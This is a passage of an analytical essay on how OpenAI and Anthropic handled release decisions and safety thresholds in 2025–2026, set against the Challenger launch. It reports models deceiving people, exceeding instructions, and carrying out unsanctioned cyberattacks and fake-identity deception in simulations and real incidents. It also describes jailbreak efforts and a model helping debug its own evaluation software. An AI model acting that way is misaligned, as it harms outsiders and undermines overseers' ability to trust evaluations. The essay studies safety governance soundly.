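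Meta's best-documented delay came in 2025, when it postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. The reported reason was not safety but engineers' doubts that the model improved enough on earlier ones. This shows that a company in a race can move a launch date when it thinks the product is too weak, so the date is a poor excuse for refusing to delay for a safety test.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 resembles the later Astra decision. The company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those safeguards to exclude sophisticated insiders. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and a product manager called the company's approach "deliberately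 more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By then Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause training in some circumstances.

### Twenty-seven days in 2026

The Astra decision is the best-documented case, mainly because OpenAI published so much about it. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and it said so publicly the next day. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

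OpenAI had set no public launch date for Astra, so it had no announced deadline to miss. But by 10 August it was already saying that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold, while smaller training runs and work on products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

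The two-week pause is weaker evidence for the framework than the restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI later explained that it had paused this training after the July incident in which its models, though not Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A company that stops after an accident is reacting to harm, and might have stopped without any written threshold. The restrictions followed from a test result, before Astra had hurt anyone.

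OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI had close rivals throughout. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI compared Astra at launch with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that Astra did better on most measures.

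None of these accounts describes anyone at OpenAI objecting to the release and being overruled. Axios lists four recent departures, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems, but gives no reasons for them. It also quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit and thinks more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a commercial reason to slow down, alongside its reasons to hurry.

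### How firm was the evidence for "Critical"?

A company eager to launch would probably rate its model too low, and OpenAI had some room to do that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. When they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, it took another 12 hours. Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

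An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, up from 34 for the previous model. But it solved none of the seven in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company looking for a reason to rate the model High instead of Critical could have cited these results, but OpenAI did not.

A high rating costs less, though, when the company that assigns it also decides what must follow. It can even serve as an advertisement.

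### What the two texts required

The first framework, from December 2023, and its April 2025 revision treat a Critical model differently.

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which unknown flaws must a Critical model be able to exploit by itself? | Flaws of every severity in all software projects | Flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems | Rated Astra Critical under the 2025 wording |
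| When may development continue? | When safeguards bring the risk down to High | When OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; until then it must halt | Paused work that lacked the new controls and continued the rest |
| When may the company release it? | When safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Judged the safeguards sufficient and released it two days later |
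| How does it check the safeguards? | By repeating the danger tests on the protected model | By measuring each safeguard against its own required level | Published results for several safeguards |

The 2025 revision was stricter in at least one respect, because it made one of the conditions for counting a model as Critical easier to meet. The 2023 version of that condition covered all software, so almost no model could meet it. Astra probably did not, since it failed against Irregular's hardest targets. Both texts also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, so Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 text.

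OpenAI's requirements for release became vaguer. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra with its safeguards was no more dangerous than a Medium model, which might, for example, double a human attacker's productivity. The company could have counted restricted access as a safeguard, so Astra might have passed. But OpenAI dropped this method in 2025, calling it flawed, and outsiders can't apply it themselves.

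In 2023, OpenAI had also worked through a very similar scenario, in which staff predict six months ahead that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity. The company stops training until it has safeguards, and an outside auditor confirms that they work before the model reaches that level. In 2026, OpenAI discovered the problem within days, in a model it had already built, so it did not have the long warning that was supposed to let people prepare without a launch in view.

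The most important gap was in the 2025 text, which required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not say what those safeguards were. Its detailed examples covered only the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, pointed out at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

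OpenAI did not manage this in time. The rewrite was still under way on 18 August 2026, and on 1 September the company was still citing the April 2025 version. So OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models after it already had such a model, in the weeks before it wanted to release it. The framework already required OpenAI to stop and think, but did not specify what would allow it to continue.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. The text requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards, and OpenAI listed stricter controls on the same day that it raised the alarm. It had also not yet confirmed the Critical rating, so on this reading it did more than it had to. But another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and OpenAI continued some training of a possibly Critical model, which would not satisfy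 someone who expected a general stop.

OpenAI's safety advisory group has little power of its own in either version. The chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it, although the board can reverse the decision. To use the 2025 exception for matching a rival's risky release, OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards and still be more careful than the rival. It did not invoke the exception in its August and September posts on Astra.

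Only one provision in the 2023 text was aimed directly at bad judgment under pressure. It required safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how the company would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The drills would have resembled the simulated failures that spaceflight teams rehearse. The 2025 revision gave them lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards. Such testing can show whether a model's protections fail, but it doesn't give managers practice in stopping a launch.

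### The model OpenAI dropped

On 28 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

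This is the strongest evidence against go fever at OpenAI. The company stopped a planned release even though an audience was arriving the next day and competitors were ready to take its customers. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so a stunt could have been expensive.

The decision was also easier than the one about Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell without GPT-6.1. It could keep the underlying model and train it further, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later. A delay of that length hurts a company in this industry, but much less than having nothing new to offer.

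The decision doesn't clearly follow from the written framework either. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1's reported fault was in how it behaved. In August OpenAI promised to demand stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training and introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before wide use inside the company, but the announcement gave no required score. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed a standard that managers had fixed beforehand or managers looked at poor results and decided against it. If they decided without a fixed standard, GPT-6.1 is an example of discretion working well.

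### Two readings of 2026

On the favorable reading, OpenAI followed its safety rules under pressure. It announced an unwelcome test result within a day, accepted the more serious rating, delayed a valuable product and then gave up that product's successor. The short delay is consistent with this reading. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, which need not be a fixed period. If engineers fix the problems in four weeks, waiting longer adds little.

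On the skeptical reading, OpenAI itself decided what a Critical model needed, which tests would show that Astra had it, and when the results were good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said "the real test" was whether the framework would hold under commercial pressure. But a framework can hardly fail that test if the company is still deciding what it requires while under that pressure.

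The decision to stop fits the favorable reading, because the threshold existed before Astra, in wording that OpenAI could not easily explain away, and it made a difference within a day. The decision to start again fits the skeptical reading, because no rule as definite governed the release. The release was not necessarily a mistake, but it isn't evidence that a rule restrained anyone.

The refusal tests show how much OpenAI had left to judgment. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent in the cyber jailbreak tests still let 8.5 percent of requests through. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at the same odds, the chance of at least one success would be

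1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The 59 percent is not an estimate of the danger, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's own refusals. But a big improvement on the previous model doesn't show whether the result is good enough. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it will choose a required level for each safeguard. Its 1 September post reported the 91.5 percent without saying what level the company had required or when it had chosen that level.

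Later evidence casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-behaved model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its task, while its predecessor tried to in 56 percent of cases. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warning that finding no failures in such tests doesn't show that a model is reliable. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

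The institute's results show the risk of letting the company that wants to release a model choose the tests. They don't show that OpenAI's judgment was biased, because OpenAI could not have known them on 1 September. A standard written in 2025 might also have left out the right test, but an outside tester with a say in the decision could have added it.

These decisions show little sign of a momentary hot state. The Astra decision took weeks, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 when excitement should have been greatest. The reports from 2024 and 2025 suggest a more ordinary problem, with companies setting the schedule first and making the testing fit it. A race incentive would explain that even if everyone involved was calm.

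### What selective reporting hides

These cases are a biased sample. Newspapers learned about the rushed tests of GPT-4o and o3 from people who were unhappy with them, and employees who think a launch went well have no reason to contact a reporter. Suppose a hypothetical company makes 40 releases and overrules a serious objection in four. If reporters hear about three of those four and only one of the other 36, readers will see objections overruled in three of the four releases they read about, when the true rate across all releases is one in ten.

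The bias can also favor the company. Most of the detailed evidence about Astra comes from OpenAI, which decided what to publish and gave the first news of the slowdown to Axios. OpenAI has been less open about other events. Jackson notes that when its agents gained access to Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Outsiders also can't count how often safety staff asked for a delay and quietly got one or gave up.

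Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because its employees talk to reporters and the company publishes long explanations. A developer that tested less and said nothing would leave hardly any public record. If publicity brings mainly criticism, companies will learn to disclose less, and the most careless ones will look no worse than before.

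OpenAI may already have much of the missing evidence. In its 2025 framework, it says it will document the advisory group's decisions and the reasons for them. If OpenAI published those records with dates, even after a year's delay, they could show when the group set each required level, whether anyone changed it after seeing the results, and how often leadership went against the group's advice. The records would need to cover every major release, including the uneventful ones. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same alignment tests would also help, because a later model can pass either by behaving better or by having to meet a lower required level.

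## When a strict rule puts pressure on the measurement

A safety rule that would force a company to stop work gives its managers an incentive to dispute the test result that triggers it. They can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough for the rule to apply, without having to defend releasing a dangerous model. Deciding whether to accept the score then requires the same kind of judgment that the rule was supposed to replace.

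The invented launch example assumed that the company measured its proxy honestly. Suppose instead that people who want to launch can raise the score by an amount *m*, perhaps by reading borderline results generously. For a given test error ε, the company now releases the model whenever θ is above −(ε + *m*), which costs (ε + *m*)²/40 on average. Averaging over all errors between −*w* and *w* gives an expected loss of

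*w*²/120 + *m*²/40.

The biased manager's loss was *b*²/40. If all her bias passes into the measurement, so that *m* = *b*, the rule does worse than she would have alone, because the test's errors add to the loss from her bias. With *b* = 4 and *w* = 4, the loss is 0.53 under the rule, compared with 0.40 for the manager alone. For these values, the rule is still better if *m* is below about 3.3.

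A rule can still work if people skew the test results somewhat, and skewing a test may be harder than talking oneself into a launch, because tests leave records that colleagues can check. But the temptation to skew results grows as the consequences of a bad score get worse. If crossing a threshold would halt a company's main product for years, the company has a strong incentive to make a small adjustment to a score near the line.

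### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. From 2023 it grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

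The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went further and said that if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own while urging the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this clause, which was in a footnote, made all the commitments conditional in principle.

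Anthropic also gave itself more discretion in measuring danger. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a required written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A written case depends more on judgment than a fixed test does, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives sensible reasons for the change, including that fixed tests could miss new dangers and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

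Honest measurement was already difficult. Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of changes that some evaluations in its first year under the policy had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Such gaps make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and nothing suggests that the gaps were deliberate.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

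Anthropic could manage the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out a dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, raised a similar doubt about the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which the company could no longer easily use them to rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own staff, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

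METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Sixteen employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would therefore have shown unanimous support for ruling out that possibility.

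Eleven chose that answer at first. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that the survey described the abilities it asked about as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

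METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months of public use. So Anthropic probably reached the right answer, but its survey was poor evidence for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, didn't expect the model to be dangerous either, but saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Anthropic could have reduced both by collecting anonymous probability estimates and publishing them all.

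Some of the testing was also hurried. The system card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to the critique *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic acknowledged there that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and that a misaligned model could exploit this. Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, but the critique calls it circular to rely on that finding, since the model had helped debug the software that would have to detect such goals. Mowshowitz complained that outside testers got only days, though he thought he would probably have been fine with releasing the model if it had been tested properly.

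The survey is not a clear example of a result distorted by fear of a pause. Crossing AI R&D-4 mainly obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic had already decided to write a similar report for Opus 4.6 whatever the survey found. A pause was a real prospect only at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | What crossing it required | What Anthropic did |
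|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, which were affordable | Applied them without settling whether the model had crossed |
| Doing an entry-level researcher's job | A written case about misalignment risks | Decided that the model had not crossed, but published a similar report |
| Helping state weapons programs, or dramatically speeding up AI research | Much stronger security, which probably meant a long pause | Replaced the requirement before deciding that any model had crossed |

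Anthropic acted on its doubts most readily where the consequences were manageable. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical fits this pattern, because OpenAI could still decide what the rating would require. But these are only a few cases, and the evidence of danger differed between them.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, began pushing for a rewrite the next month, and led it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

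Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he saw "little discernible public benefit" in it. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure.

Karnofsky was arguing for his own revision, and one commenter pointed out that he also stood to gain financially from Anthropic's success through his marriage, so he is not a neutral witness. But few companies would want an employee to say publicly that their risk assessments were under this kind of pressure, so his account is good evidence that the pressure existed. Outsiders still have only his word that it changed nothing.

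He also argues that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. His main example is the effort to stop people from tricking models into helping with weapons. The ASL-3 standard made this a public goal, and he believes it got busy teams across the company to cooperate on work that many would otherwise have neglected. The requirements for the higher thresholds didn't have this effect because they were so daunting that staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

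Even the success is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied that a determined person could still get past any model's protections in about ten hours. Others answered that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards were not meant to cover. One of the researchers behind that example said they had later found a way around the protections against biological weapons too. This took roughly 40 hours of work, and the flaw was fixed after they reported it.

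### The grey zone

Under an if-then commitment, a threshold is either crossed or not, but Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a risk can't be shown to be either low or high. More than nine months after Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk that prompted them was high. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer support a strong argument for safety, though they didn't prove danger either. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

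The policy was written in the hope that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. A company that stops as soon as it can't prove safety will stop alone, with little evidence to convince anyone else. Karnofsky thinks the company would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. But a company that waits for proof of danger may release several dangerous models before it has that proof.

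### What version 3 changed

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in its log that ruling out AI R&D-4 required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the hardest security requirements into the second category. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

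Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than retaining a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that Anthropic largely evaluates itself.

The policy still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. These conditions deal with the race more directly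 than the old promise did, but Anthropic could now be tempted to shade its judgment of its competitors. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply.

### Loosening a rule as it starts to matter

Critics say Anthropic did what precommitment is supposed to prevent when it rewrote its rule just as the rule was about to become burdensome. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, though he says he has seen few details of who promised what.

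Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka cited, replied that he had been describing what the policy said, not whether it might change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison fairly describes how people understood the promise, but it doesn't show that keeping it would have made anyone safer.

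Karnofsky's best defense is that the original rule was badly designed. Habryka partly agrees. He had warned that the security requirements were unachievable and that Anthropic would change them before they applied. When Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, he too doubted that a company could protect its models from the best-equipped states if powerful AI came soon. He assumed that companies would object to impossible demands or would "figure something out" later. This resembles the rash promises people make when they can't yet feel how hard they will be to keep.

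Another commenter compared the promise to nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate works only if the other side believes it, even though carrying it out would do no good. Karnofsky answers that some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promise did not restrain those rivals, but it might still have protected Anthropic from its own bad judgment. A third critic argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate danger, people should doubt the company's ability to govern itself, and the company should not respond by committing to less.

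A company would be less tempted to skew its results if there were no penalty or if someone else controlled the measurement, but only the second change would keep the pause. That change would need an outside judge whom both the company and its critics trusted. Karnofsky says Anthropic was still working out which organizations could do even the more limited job of reviewing its risk reports.

### What a rule from 2020 would have required

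Some people argue that developers should act as though they had written if-then commitments several years ago. A rule from 2020 might have required companies to stop development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims, and to resume only once safety researchers agreed on safeguards. Models have since done such things, as Astra did in the British government's simulations, so that rule would have stopped development by now.

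The exercise shows how far standards have moved, as a record of the original no-erosion standard would have shown for the shuttle's seals. But anyone who writes a rule today as if it were 2020 knows what happened next and can choose a condition that models have already met. Waiting for researchers to agree could also turn a pause into a permanent ban.

Rules that companies have published make a fairer test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A year later, Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first set, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing. The company may have learned more about the risk, or its commitment may have eroded. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by listing each threshold it has relaxed, the danger that threshold was meant to prevent,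 and the evidence that led to the change. The absence of a disaster would not be enough evidence, as NASA's experience with the seals showed.

### Making an honest answer cheaper

Anthropic's handling of AI R&D-4 suggests one way to protect the measurement. Anthropic promised the extra report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the report did not depend on a doubtful finding. This works for any safeguard that is easy enough to apply early. For more burdensome safeguards, a company could replace the single threshold with several steps, so that a worrying score first triggers an outside test and a short delay. The company would then gain less from shading the score at each step.

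Outside reviewers help only if the company can't control what they see or publish. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's unusually critical review, but it didn't do so or redact anything. Version 3 requires an outside review only when a report covers a model at the highest threshold and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

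## Is an AI release like a rocket launch?

Deciding whether to release an AI system is like the Challenger launch decision in that people who have worked toward a date must judge whether a worrying result is bad enough to stop them. But the two decisions differ in ways that affect what a safety rule should require, and when.

| | Shuttle launch | AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | No, once the boosters ignite | Partly, if the developer hosts the model; no, if it publishes the weights |
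| Is there one moment of decision? | Yes, at the end of the countdown | Often not, because companies widen access in stages |
| How often does it recur? | Nine times in 1985 | About once a month at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| How soon does failure show? | After 73 seconds, for Challenger | After days or months, and sometimes before release |
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly the crew | Often outsiders who never agreed to the risk |

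### What it is worth to be able to turn back

Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to activities that damage nature. A country that leaves a valley wild this year can still develop it next year, but if it develops the valley now, it can't restore it after learning what was lost. Arrow and Fisher showed that when damage can't be undone, uncertainty lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

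The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model will be in use for ten months. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe and doing 1 unit of good a month, and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and doing 3 units of harm a month. Tests will show which is true within a month, whether or not the company has released the model.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
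|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2.0 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it after a month if it is dangerous | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 | 7.4 |
| Wait a month, then release only a safe model | 0.8 × 9 | 7.2 |

Waiting a month to publish the weights is worth 5.2 units more than publishing them now, though publishing now still looks worthwhile because 2 units are better than none. For a hosted model, waiting is slightly worse than releasing now, unless a dangerous model could do more than 4 units of harm in its first month, because withdrawing it would then come too late.

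Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, used the example of a dam to answer early critics who dismissed the idea of irreversibility. Some said that everything is irreversible because time doesn't run backwards, and others that people can reverse anything if they spend enough. Engineers can remove a dam, but the sediment and landslides it caused will have changed the valley. Similarly, a company that withdraws a model can't undo a cyberattack already carried out with it.

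Fisher also points out that an irreversible step is sometimes right, and that caution can be irreversible too. A country can't recover what it spent cutting emissions if global warming turns out to be mild. Similarly, a developer that waits may lose its lead for good.

The example assumes that a month's delay is harmless and will produce an answer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Models already in use stay dangerous while a developer pauses work on the next one. Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. In Gan's scenario, which relies on forecasters' judgments, researchers must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly risk under a fixed limit. This would take at least 17 months with all the company's computing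 power, and development can last at most 30 months before the company loses its lead over a rival. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule could meet both the limit and the deadline.

### Hosted models, published weights and staged access

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off access within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a restricted version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's protections. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), general access to Fable 5 resumed on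 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If the recall was a mistake, the government could at least reverse it in 19 days. But the government forced this withdrawal, and managers may be much slower to pull a popular product themselves. OpenAI did withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it had an earlier version to go back to.

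Nobody can take back published weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, share copies and train away its safeguards. The same is true of stolen weights that the developer meant to keep private. Competitors can also copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic gave Fable 5 filters against distillation, partly because a copy might lack the original's safeguards.

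Staged access lies in between. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies adopting AI, which can deploy it at once, wait or run a small pilot. In the model, a pilot costs money but teaches a company things about its own organization that waiting wouldn't, and the company can still abandon the project afterwards.

Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview, the first model as capable as Fable 5. In April it gave the model only to selected cyber defenders and operators of critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone, but only once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Fable 5 followed two months later. Anthropic wanted to release it as soon as it safely could, so it accepted that the filters would block many harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Hurrying can lead a company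 to release a less convenient product instead of weakening its safeguards, as it did here.

OpenAI left itself less room to change course with GPT-5.6. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners at first. But when the preview began on 26 June, OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it planned a general release in the coming weeks, and it released the model on 9 July. A pilot has little option value if only very alarming news could stop the next stage.

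A pilot can also miss the most important danger, which is misuse by criminals. Companies choose vetted users because they seem unlikely to misuse a model, so a pilot shows little about what criminals would try.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. It first gave the model to business customers in Daybreak, its program for approved cyber defenders, and planned to add ordinary subscribers over the following days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. A staged release gives managers several chances to stop, which NASA didn't have after ignition. But someone uneasy may let the first stage go ahead because it is small, and the later ones because the first went well.

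### The same decision every month

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list eight general model launches from 5 February to 1 September, or one about every 30 days. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists five general releases of language models between 9 July and 26 October, or one about every 27 days. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6.2 in November. Together, the two companies made at least 16 general releases in 2026, not counting restricted models. By comparison, NASA launched the shuttle 24 times in the almost five years before the Challenger disaster.

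Most of these releases posed no new kind of danger. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, for example, as nearly as capable as Fable 5 at half the price. Still, gradual erosion seems a better model for monthly release decisions than a single heated night. Managers can't stay highly excited from February to November, but each release gives them a recent precedent for the next.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it defended Fable 5 in June, arguing that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This is a sensible way to judge how much danger one more model adds, but if every developer uses it, each release raises the level of risk against which the next is judged. The total risk can then grow a great deal without anyone approving a large increase. NASA similarly came to judge seal damage by what earlier flights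 had survived.

Slow feedback makes erosion more likely. The UK's AI Security Institute reported Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations 25 days after the model's release. By then OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, and it released another the next day.

Frequent releases don't prove that standards have fallen. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block more harmless requests than any earlier model's filters did, to leave a wider margin for error. Frequent releases also give staff practice, and a flaw in one model can lead to better tests for the next. But stricter safeguards don't rule out a decline in standards, because a more capable model needs stronger protection just to keep the risk the same.

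### Danger before release

The biggest difference from a rocket launch is that an AI model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In 1967, a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a launch rehearsal, but it didn't spread beyond the launch site. A model under test may be able to reach other companies' computers.

This happened to OpenAI in July 2026. According to a statement it published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), the company was testing how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the safeguards it uses for customers.

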